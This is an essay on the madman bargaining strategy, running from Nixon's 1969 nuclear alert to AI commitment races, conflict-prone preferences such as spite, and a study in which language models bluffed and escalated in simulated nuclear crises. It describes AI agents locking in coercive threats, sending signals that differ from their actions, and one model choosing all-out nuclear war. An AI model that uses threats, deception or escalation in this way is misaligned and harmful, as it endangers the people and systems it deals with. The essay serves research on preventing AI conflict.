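# The madman strategy for AI agents: irrational commitment as bargaining leverage

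## Why seeming irrational can win concessions, and how Nixon tried it in 1969

The madman strategy means seeking concessions by being, or seeming to be, someone who will carry out a threat whatever the consequences. The name comes from Richard Nixon, who as US president in 1969 hoped that a reputation for being slightly unhinged would help end the Vietnam War. Researchers now study how the strategy might apply to AI agents, which may be able to use code to bind themselves more firmly than people can. Machiavelli recommended feigning madness in 1517, but theorists only began to study the idea seriously in the 1950s, when nuclear weapons made the familiar problem of making threats credible much worse.

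A threat has to be credible, meaning that the other side believes it. People tend not to believe threats that would ruin whoever carried them out, so the most terrible threats may be the easiest to ignore. If a government announces that it will fight a nuclear war over the status of one city, its opponent will probably expect it to look at the likely casualties when the day comes and find an excuse to hold back.

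In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that a bargainer can make a position believable by giving up some freedom of choice. Suppose a man wants to buy a house for $16,000, although it is worth $20,000 to him. Telling the seller that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows what the house is worth to him and expects him to give way. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who has seen the contract can no longer expect him to give way. A step that binds one's own later choices in this way is called a commitment. Schelling also noted that a commitment is weak if it can be undone cheaply. The seller could, for example, offer the third person a small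 sum to cancel the bet.

The other route is to seem not to care about the consequences. Schelling remarked that a stranger at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling treated rationality as a set of separate attributes, including being able to hear, getting one's mail and having sensible agents. He pointed out that losing one of them can sometimes help a person under threat, for example by making it impossible to receive an extortionist's demand.

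In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a lecture from March 1959, Daniel Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational (or, like Hitler, actually be so). Ellsberg, a strategic analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, devoted a whole lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", to the last of these. The political scientist Roseanne McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), calls that lecture the first and most complete statement of the theory. The lecture describes two kinds of madness. One is unpredictability, where the victim comes to think that the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". The other is a consistent pursuit of abnormal aims, as when a leader is indifferent to the costs of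 war or will accept nothing short of total victory. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant all this as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice.

Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, similarly suggested in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) that looking a little crazy might induce an adversary to stand down. Kahn saw the contest as one of nerve as much as strength. He defined escalation as a "competition in risk-taking", according to a review of his later book *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books.

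### When conceding pays

An adversary may need to seem only slightly mad to win a concession. Suppose he demands 8 of the 10 units the two of you are dividing and threatens a fight if you refuse. Conceding leaves you with 2. Refusing gets you 5 if he is bluffing and −10 if he means it. If p is the probability that he means it, refusing gets you 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p on average, which is less than the 2 you get by conceding once p exceeds 0.2.

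So you should concede whenever you see more than a 20 percent chance that he would go through with it. He only has to convince you that he might be mad. If the fight were worth −300 to you instead of −10, a 1 percent chance would be enough. This is why Ellsberg thought unpredictability was so useful against opponents who can tolerate only a tiny risk of war.

This reasoning assumes that conceding keeps you safe. A threat implies a promise, called the assurance, that whoever complies will escape the punishment. Schelling noted that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with this promise. If q is the chance that the adversary attacks you even after you concede, again leaving you with −10, then conceding is worth 2(1 − q) − 10q, or 2 − 12q. When p is one half, refusing is worth −2.5, so conceding is better only if q is below 37.5 percent.

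This is a problem for the madman, because the wild behaviour that raises p can easily raise q as well. In the extreme case, he is equally likely to attack whether you concede or refuse. Conceding is then worth 2 − 12p and refusing 5 − 15p, so refusing is better for any p below 1. However frightening he is, you have no reason to concede if it doesn't make an attack less likely.

The example also has only one madman. When both sides can press their demands, the game is Chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield and the worst outcome comes when neither does. The philosopher Bertrand Russell described the sport behind the name in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*. Two fast cars start from opposite ends of a long straight road, each keeping its wheels on the white line, and the drivers wait to see who swerves. Suppose each side gets 5 if both hold back and −10 if both press, while a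 side that presses alone gets 8 and leaves the other 2. If neither can tell what the other will do, the equilibrium is for each to press one time in five. Pressing and holding back then both average 4.4, and both sides press and crash in one encounter out of 25.

A driver who dislikes those odds can try to change them beforehand. A New Statesman article on Chicken as a metaphor for nuclear strategy mentions feigning drunkenness and throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Both tactics are sensible if the other driver sees them in time, but disastrous if he has just thrown out his own wheel. Schelling imagined a similar failure in which two bargainers each sign and mail a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. No sale is then possible, even though many prices would have suited them both.

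Even without a crash, stubbornness wastes time. In 2000 the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul analysed bargaining in which each side has some small chance of being irrationally stubborn, that is, of demanding a fixed share and never taking less. They showed that rational bargainers imitate the stubborn ones, because a bargainer who reveals himself as rational ends up accepting the other side's terms. Each holds out and gives in only at some random moment, so agreement comes late and both lose by the delay. The waits can be long. If two rational bargainers each insist on 8 of the 10 units, and delay costs them 3 percent of the value per day, each gives in at a rate of only about 1 percent per day. (A day's wait costs 3 percent of the 2 units on offer, or 0.06, and has to be worth it for a 1 percent chance of gaining 6 more.)

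### Nixon's secret alert

H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, recalled in a 1978 memoir how the president had explained his plan. "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob," Nixon reportedly said. Aides would slip word to the North Vietnamese that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. By Haldeman's account, Nixon predicted that the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

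Declassified records provide stronger evidence than a conversation remembered nine years later. Burr and Kimball (2015), two historians who spent years getting the records declassified, published a 1972 memorandum in which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, described the strategy to a Defense Department official. The aim was to make opponents suspect that Nixon and Kissinger "might be 'crazy'" and ready to go much further than they had so far. In March 1969, Kissinger had already sent Nixon a paper that proposed making the Soviets, North Vietnam's main suppliers, worry that Washington might be losing patience and "may get out of control".

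Nixon thought he had seen this work. He was Dwight Eisenhower's vice president when the Korean War ended in 1953, and Eisenhower believed that a nuclear warning to China, passed through the Indian prime minister, had played a decisive part. When State Department officials searched for that warning in 1965, they found no record of anything so specific. Burr and Kimball think other considerations mattered far more to Mao. So Nixon probably drew the wrong lesson from Korea, or at least one that nobody had checked.

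Nixon spent much of 1969 looking for a way to frighten Hanoi. The US Navy rehearsed laying mines to make the North Vietnamese expect a blockade of the port of Haiphong. When this achieved nothing, Nixon and Kissinger warned of "measures of great consequence and force" unless Hanoi responded by 1 November, and planners prepared a real attack, code-named DUCK HOOK. The plan at first involved only mining but later added bombing. Large antiwar demonstrations due in October and November helped persuade Nixon to drop the attack, and he ordered a secret nuclear alert instead.

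The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. According to documents that the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published in 2002, crews loaded bombers with nuclear weapons and prepared nuclear-armed flights over eastern Alaska. The navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could, and warships manoeuvred from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan. Although the alert was part of a madman act, it was planned cautiously. The planners had to get the Soviets' attention without alarming them, while keeping the American public and the allies from noticing. They rejected extra reconnaissance flights along the Soviet border because of the risk of incidents.

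The people who staged the 1969 nuclear alert did not know its purpose. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote afterwards that he could hardly measure the operation's success when "the objectives of the test are unknown", according to a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), concluded that Nixon wanted to show Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* also describes officials who fought some of the president's orders and ignored others, and commanders who carried out still others with extra vigour because it suited their own organizations. Their actions distorted any such signal, because much of what a Soviet observer could have seen reflected the habits of the American military rather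 than Nixon's state of mind.

US officials were unsure whether Moscow had noticed the alert. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, a defense secretary's briefing for 20 October included the question of whether Soviet or North Vietnamese sources were picking up the tests. Two days later Wheeler reported that the Soviet navy had noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden. But on 27 October the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern, and no trace of the alert in Soviet or Chinese news media or diplomacy. Hanoi did not give Nixon the settlement he wanted. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests that the Soviets may not have cared, may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon believed, or may have missed the alert. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump’s Madman Act Doesn’t Work*, hold that Moscow eventually detected it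 but could not tell what it meant. They mention some evidence that the Soviets took it as pressure to back off from their border conflict with China.

That reading might even have been correct. The State Department's documentary history of the period devotes a chapter to the alert, but its editors, who had access to the full classified record, found no definitive explanation. They suggest that Nixon may have wanted Moscow to believe he was ready to use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, so that it would press Hanoi to negotiate. Or he may have wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China, and the volume includes intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities. Kissinger's memoirs do not mention the alert, except perhaps in a remark that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" over the Soviet threats to China.

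Evidence from the time better supports the Vietnam explanation. On 17 October, during the alert, Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" going on to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam. That account doesn't mention China, though Nixon could have had both aims. If the China explanation is right, the alert is much weaker evidence about the madman strategy than people usually suppose. Under either explanation, the Kremlin was unlikely to understand the signal, since it baffled even Nixon's top general.

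### Tests of the theory

We can't tell from one badly staged attempt whether the idea is sound. Seitz and Talmadge, who reviewed the wider historical record in 2020, think that three problems recur. One is credibility, because reputations form early and a leader who wants to seem mad has to be reckless all the time. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, blustered about nuclear war over Berlin in the late 1950s. Nixon was impressed at first but then judged it a bluff, and the Americans stayed in West Berlin. Seitz and Talmadge see the same weakness in Donald Trump's tariff threats of 2025, because Trump retreated from the most extreme ones when markets fell. Some observers on Wall Street reportedly call this behaviour TACO, short for "Trump Always Chickens Out". Seitz and Talmadge accept that Trump has won concessions, from Britain for instance, but attribute them to American economic weight.

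Communication is a problem because erratic behaviour hides what the person wants, as it did in October 1969. Assurance is a problem because someone who keeps changing his terms gives nobody a reason to accept them. People obey a police officer who says "stop or I'll shoot", but they have less reason to obey one who might shoot even if they stop. That risk is the probability q from the example above. Assurance seems the most fundamental of the three problems, because better acting would help with credibility and clearer messages would help with communication, but a madman who is entirely believable may only make q larger.

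McManus argues that whether seeming mad helps a leader bargain depends on the kind of madness. She classifies leaders by whether opponents think they calculate normally from extreme preferences or sometimes fail to weigh consequences at all, and by whether opponents expect this only over particular issues or provocations or in everything. The table gives her predictions for coercive bargaining, with the case she chose to illustrate each.

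| | Extreme preferences | Failure to weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Only in particular situations | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
| In everything | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush) | Harmful (Muammar al-Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan) |

The reasoning again depends on assurance. An opponent can give up a province to a leader who is fanatical about that province alone without much fear of another demand. But if the leader is fanatical about everything, each concession strengthens him for the next demand, so the opponent may prefer to fight now. McManus and Andrew Kydd had earlier drawn the same lesson from a formal model, in which a state that would suffer less from war can find it harder to win concessions peacefully if it can still attack after getting what it asked for.

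The British response to Hitler in 1938 fits McManus's argument fairly well. In early September, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain lamented that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". After meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". According to McManus, the British thought Hitler would sacrifice almost anything to unite the German people, and believed or at least hoped that his extremism stopped there. Britain and France gave way over the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Six months later, German troops were in Prague. The strategy worked because Britain and France assured themselves that Hitler would stop, which he had no intention of doing, and it could hardly have worked on them for long. Four cases chosen to match four types can't prove much, and McManus presents them only as a check on whether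 the theory is plausible.

McManus's statistical study, "Crazy like a Fox?", however, found that a reputation for madness makes general deterrence more likely to fail, meaning that others are more likely to challenge the leader in the first place. It also found that the reputation rarely helps once a crisis has begun. Opponents may resist early because they fear what a mad leader will do next, which would explain these results. In laboratory negotiation experiments that McManus cites, by contrast, people who showed anger or emotional inconsistency won larger concessions, but participants in a laboratory don't usually have to fear a later attack.

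The most favourable recent evidence comes from five survey experiments in Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023). Respondents read different versions of a scenario, which lets a researcher vary a leader's apparent madness while holding the country's strength and the issue at stake fixed, as no historical case allows. Schwartz found that perceived madness brings limited advantages against foreign adversaries, and regards this as clearer support for the theory than most earlier studies had given it. But perceived madness also significantly hurt leaders at home, which may cancel part of the gain. Survey answers are only indirect evidence of what a cabinet would decide in a real crisis. Still, the domestic result suggests that an elected leader, unlike Schelling's lone man on the porch, has to worry about how his own voters will react when he tries to look mad to his enemies.

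## How AI agents could lock themselves into incompatible demands

Nixon could only hope that Hanoi would believe he might not back down, but a software agent might be able to prove that it won't by rewriting its own code to remove that option. That would make the madman strategy much stronger for a single agent. However, several agents might do this at once and lock themselves into incompatible demands.

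The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that consequentialist agents would feel pressure to bind themselves as early as possible, and that this could end in disaster for all of them. He uses "consequentialist" in an unusually narrow sense, to mean an agent that chooses purely by what will follow from each option and doesn't care how it came to face those options. If such an agent were robbed at gunpoint, it would compare losing its money with being shot, and ignore the fact that the robber has no right to threaten it.

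Kokotajlo calls consequentialist agents "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and "cowards" because they will give in to any threat they believe if resisting would be worse for them. Concern for reputation usually keeps both tendencies in check, since even a consequentialist won't give in if that invites more threats later. But reputation may matter little when the stakes of a single encounter are high enough.

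If two agents like this play Chicken, whichever throws out its steering wheel first wins, because the other learns of it and swerves. So each wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, which Kokotajlo calls a commitment race. Being first depends less on when an agent commits than on what it knows about its opponent at that point. An agent that keeps thinking about its opponent may work out what the opponent has already done, and then it has to swerve. Each agent therefore has a reason to stop thinking about its opponent early, even though that is what most needs thought. Each gains by binding itself while it is still ignorant, even though they would all do better if they all learned more before committing.

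In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs, neither of them greedy, think about game theory, foresee that others may try to bully them, and alter themselves to punish bullies severely. But they define bullying differently. One takes it to mean demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give. Both are standard formulas for dividing things fairly. The Nash solution picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for.

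Suppose two AIs must divide 100 units, and the first could use all of them while the second could use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If the first AI follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they demand about 117 units in total. Each thinks its own demand is fair, so when they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully and they go to war.

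Ordinary demands can clash in the same way. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AIs. In its April 2026 research plan, *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

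Suppose an AI that demands 40 always gets it, but if both AIs demand 60, neither gets anything. If each thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other will settle for 40, demanding 60 yields 0.7 × 60 = 42 on average, slightly more than the safe 40, so both demand 60 and get nothing.

Both AIs calculated correctly, but each wrongly expected the other to yield, when the other was reasoning the same way. An AI that noticed this would lower its estimate of the chance that its opponent would yield, and if the estimate fell below two-thirds, it would ask for 40 instead. But if it expects its opponent to notice too and ask for 40, demanding 60 becomes attractive again. Making a clash more harmful would help somewhat. If each side lost 10 units in a clash instead of getting nothing, demanding 60 would be worth only 39 to an AI that was 70 percent sure its opponent would yield. An AI that was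 80 percent sure would still demand 60.

An AI could try to avoid incompatible demands by making a demand it can withdraw. For example, it could ask for 60 but commit to dropping to 40 if it verifies that the other side has locked in 60. DiGiovanni points out that an opponent who knows about this clause can exploit it by making a high demand. The flexible AI would then get 40, which is less than the 42 it expects from standing firm, so it may choose not to be flexible.

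### Bluffing and automated threats

Nobody could verify whether Nixon meant his threats, but AIs may be able to let others verify their commitments. Clifton (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AIs with broadly human-level abilities or better) could make copies of themselves and let their counterparts examine the copies until they understood what commitments were in place. An inspector might then catch an AI that was only pretending to have bound itself, while a real commitment would be more credible than Nixon's threats. Inspection might also ease the problem of assurance, since a counterpart could learn from the same code that an agent will punish refusal and that it will leave a compliant victim alone.

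Bluffing is safer than real commitment because a bluffer can back down, as Nixon and Khrushchev both could. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks us to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been able to make any commitment she liked. An AI that can alter its own code might have that ability.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) studied how people respond to a threat that a machine will carry out. They asked British respondents to imagine that in 2030 Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

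Among 800 members of the public, automation added about 12 percentage points to the perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people and milder wording, participants again found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, which showed both versions to 117 members of Parliament, the politicians put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent for each, but were nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down.

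Automation also made the first group more afraid of accidents. Their estimate of the chance that Russia would launch by mistake, even if NATO stayed behind the red line, rose by more than 13 points. This is the probability q from the earlier example of dividing 10 units, and it weakens the threat. With the payoffs used there, a 12-point rise in p adds about 1.8 units to the case for conceding, and a 13-point rise in q takes away about 1.6. Those payoffs were invented, so this is only an illustration, but it may help explain why a clear gain in credibility didn't change more minds. (The politicians did not think accidents were significantly more likely.)

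All the respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, but in reality such an order would be hard to confirm. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state would be very unlikely to share the system's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A government could therefore bluff about automation, much as Nixon bluffed about his temper. AIs might be just as reluctant to let others inspect them. Clifton suggests that copies of the AIs could inspect one another in private and report back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain, but nobody knows whether that would be practical.

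### Why rational agents fight

Clifton, building on work by the political scientist James Fearon, sorts the causes of bargaining failure between rational agents into three main groups. A bargaining failure is a conflict in which every side would have preferred another outcome they could have reached.

One cause is private information. A country may not know how strong or determined its rival is, and the rival may have reasons to hide it. Feigned madness exploits this uncertainty by keeping the opponent unsure what the madman would sacrifice. AIs could misjudge one another in the same way. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, describes a case in which one system believes its threat is credible while the other takes it for a bluff. The difference might come only from the random numbers each network started with or the opponents it met in training.

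Another cause of war is the inability to commit to peace. A country that expects a neighbour to become much stronger may attack now, because the neighbour can't bind itself not to use that strength later. The madman's assurance problem is of this kind, because he can't bind himself to leave people alone if they comply.

The remaining cause is miscoordination. There may be many peaceful settlements, but each side holds out for a different one. Clifton's central example is incompatible commitments, which are what a commitment race leads to. Better inspection and firmer promises could greatly reduce the problems of private information and broken agreements, but they don't remove this one, because agents may still have to commit before they know what others have committed to. They could even make it worse. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could embolden agents to threaten more often,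 and reports that some of CLR's unpublished modelling suggests the same.

The madman strategy carries a different risk for AIs than for human leaders. A human leader who tries it usually risks being disbelieved, or being believed but not trusted to stop. For AIs that can prove their commitments, the risk is that two of them commit to incompatible demands at the same time.

All of this assumes that the agents would rather not fight. Training might instead produce what Clifton calls conflict-prone preferences, which shrink the range of outcomes an agent prefers to conflict. Spite and unforgivingness are two examples. A spiteful agent partly enjoys the damage a fight does to its opponent. Two unforgiving agents who want different settlements will behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit.

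Spite narrows the range of deals that two agents will both accept. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and a fight would leave each with 30 on average. If each cares only about its own share, both prefer any split between 30 and 70 to fighting. If each also counts every unit the other gets as a loss of half a unit, neither will accept less than about 43, which leaves only splits between 43 and 57. If each dislikes the other's gains as much as it likes its own, no split is better for both than fighting.

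If only one of the agents is spiteful, however, its share must fall between 43 and 70, and it will probably do better than an ordinary agent would. It has the madman's advantage without pretending to be mad. Its spite resembles Ellsberg's second kind of madness, the consistent pursuit of abnormal aims.

Developers could select for spite without meaning to. If they keep the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent gains by giving up one point to make its opponent lose three. Clifton compares this to the evolutionary pressures that biologists have proposed to explain spite in nature, and cites a 2003 model by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi in which stubborn bargainers can persist in an evolving population when being more rational has a disadvantage. AIs could also pick up such traits from people. Torges mentions that a system might learn to reject offers it considers unfair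 by imitating humans who do so. People in negotiations also often wrongly assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt their own, and an AI trying to infer our values could mistake this error for spite.

How to prevent an agent's stubbornness depends on whether the agent chose it or acquired it in training. Advice about the dangers of racing might persuade an agent that is still deciding whether to commit. It may do little for an agent that prefers fighting to settling for less, and developers would have to look for the source of that preference in the training environment.

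### Conditional commitments

Kokotajlo's agents seem to have only two choices: lock in a demand or give way to someone who has. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) gives agents more flexibility. Its two agents, Alice and Bob, each eventually commit to a program, a procedure that uses information about the other's program to decide what to demand. Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if they disagree. Two agents using this program could settle on half each, without either having to rush to fix a demand before the other does.

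Before choosing a program, Alice and Bob can also make partial commitments. Alice could publish a rule that her bargaining must be impartial, or hand the bargaining to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, and work out her exact demands after she has learned more. She could also stop herself from learning about Bob's commitments. If he knows that an early demand can't influence her, he has less reason to make one. But this is risky, because Bob might do the same.

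These tools make a race avoidable, but they don't guarantee agreement. In the follow-up *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni asks why Bob wouldn't just read Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice can add a clause that demands more if Bob has looked. She would have reason to, because someone who checks her demands first is probably preparing to accommodate them. In the earlier example, Bob would then get 40 by looking and an expected 42 by not looking. A similar clause works against Bob if he commits, without looking, to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, because Alice can demand more from such programs. DiGiovanni doesn't think a clash is inevitable or that risking one must be rational, since both depend on how much risk Bob will accept and what he expects Alice to do.

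Agents could also agree in advance on what to do if their demands are incompatible. Clifton describes layered commitments under which incompatible demands trigger a second round of bargaining, and a third if that fails too. CLR's main proposed safeguard, the safe Pareto improvement, is a fallback of this general kind.

### Would capable agents wait?

Kokotajlo argues that even an AI clever enough to rewrite itself and foresee the danger might commit too early, because foresight doesn't remove the incentive. The agent will weigh the benefits of further thought against the advantage of committing early, and that advantage pushes it to commit much sooner than it otherwise should, perhaps before it is wise.

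Kokotajlo considers two other reasons for optimism. The first is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so perhaps they would be rare among AIs. But an AI might be able to bind itself for life on a whim by changing its code, which people can't do. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about their reputations. The second is that any AI foolish enough to accept the argument "commit now, before the others do" would accept many other silly arguments too, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is right but wouldn't count on it.

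Clifton adds that early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can design transparent successors or scrutinise a rival's code. If several are competing, an AI that stops to make itself transparent may fall behind. Even much later, an AI civilisation's willingness to fight might be so complicated that others could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations.

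Superhuman bargaining skill may not be enough to prevent incompatible demands either. Torges doubts that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev would have been certain to resolve the Cuban missile crisis. Two AIs with different ideas of fairness could try to agree on which to use, but each idea favours a different AI, so they would have to bargain over that choice too.

One reply is that an agent can protect itself without being unreasonable. If it thinks half is fair and someone demands 60 percent, it can accept slightly less than five times in six. The demander then averages just under 50 percent, so it gains nothing by asking for more than half. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, objects that this deters only opponents who adjust their demands to the policy. An opponent may have deliberately fixed its demand without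 looking, for the same reason the fair-minded agent fixed its policy. When they meet, they will fight at least one time in six. The same objection applies to agents that make no early commitments but later do whatever an earlier, less informed version of themselves would have wanted to commit to. This could keep them from making stupid commitments. But if both ignore what they have learned about the other's demand, they are again playing Chicken without taking the other's move into account.

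*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an agent can take as long as it likes to commit, provided it doesn't look at the other side's commitment first. The agent can also scale its punishments to how far the two sides' demands conflict. Under the proposed rule, two agents who each demand 51 percent of a pie would each get 47 percent instead of nothing. If they each demanded 60 percent under a similar rule, they would each get 20 percent.

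Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could safely make an exception for opponents that had bound themselves before learning of the exception. Yielding to them would avoid a fight without encouraging imitators. But if enough agents reasoned this way, binding oneself early and in ignorance would become advantageous again, and the race could resume. The author still thinks the graded punishments might stop a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

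These arguments don't show that conflict is likely. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because more opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. But the exceptions could be terrible, and we don't know what AIs will believe about one another when the stakes are high. An AI might try to predict a rival from its past behaviour, but DiGiovanni points out that most of that behaviour may come from encounters where far less was at stake.

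## Language models that played the madman in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models lead rival nuclear powers through a series of simulated crises. The models could not bind themselves by rewriting their code, so they had to rely on threats, bluffs and reputation, as Nixon did. They repeatedly misjudged one another based on past behaviour. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne labelled one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, "The Madman".

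The other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

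The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, with diplomatic protests, conventional attacks and limited nuclear strikes in between. Each action had a hidden score, and the side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores. A side won the game if it built a large enough lead. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

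### What unpredictability earned

Gemini wrote in one game that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". It treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29 percent of its turns, compared with 14 percent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. In *Shall we play a game?*, a shorter account of the study, Payne (2026) compares this directly to Nixon's theory.

Gemini's actions roughly matched its signals only half the time. It did more than it signaled about as often as it did less, so an opponent couldn't assume either. It was also the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of one game. The table's win and loss counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

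| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won–lost, all games | 8–4 | 6–6 | 4–8 |
| Won–lost, no deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| Won–lost, with a deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Actions that went further than the signal | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Opponents' ratings of "highly credible" for its signals | 51% | 52% | 21% |

Gemini's opponents distrusted it but showed little sign of fearing it. By Payne's count, Gemini used nuclear weapons on nine turns where the opponent's response could be observed, and the opponent de-escalated after only one of them.

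Claude was more selective about exceeding its signals. Its milder actions matched what it had signalled 84 percent of the time, but 70 percent of its moderate actions and 60 percent of its most severe ones went further than it had announced. Grouping the results by action exaggerates the contrast a little, because a severe action leaves more room for a milder signal. In one game, Claude signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, then threatened the enemy's cities and demanded surrender. It never chose all-out war in any game. Opponents could see Claude's recent record on every turn, but they didn't adapt.

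Gemini resembles Ellsberg's first kind of madman, who might do anything. Claude is closer to the second kind, who wants one thing abnormally badly. GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude's willingness to accept the consequences of escalation reinforced its claim that the disputed territory was vital. McManus predicted that this narrower reputation would help a leader more, and Claude did win twice as many games as Gemini.

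The evidence is thin, however. Gemini and Claude each won three of their six games against GPT-5.2, so their records differ only because Claude won five of the six games they played against each other. If every game were a coin toss, a player would win at most one game in six, as Gemini did against Claude, about 11 percent of the time, and at most four in 12, Gemini's overall record, about 19 percent of the time.

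Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play far more than Gemini's. GPT-5.2 mostly held back when there was no deadline and lost every such game against another model, but under a deadline it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. In a 20-turn game, after GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for a long time, Gemini concluded that it was bluffing and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2 had seemed the least mad of the models, and its restraint was part of the reason Gemini underestimated the danger.

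### Threats and concessions

Opponents usually did not de-escalate after a threat of any kind. They did so after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. After actual nuclear use, the rate was 18 percent by one of Payne's counts and 14 percent by another. The models also issued 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, so its opponents came to ignore them. We can't tell from these rates whether threats helped without also knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

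No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which the models did on about 7 percent of moves. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputations.

The game's rules may offer a simpler explanation. A side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory at once, and several scenarios included warnings to leaders that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack. The assurance problem arose too, because a winner couldn't commit to stopping after it gained something. One side's territorial gain was also always the other's loss, whereas a real dispute usually has some settlement that both sides prefer to war.

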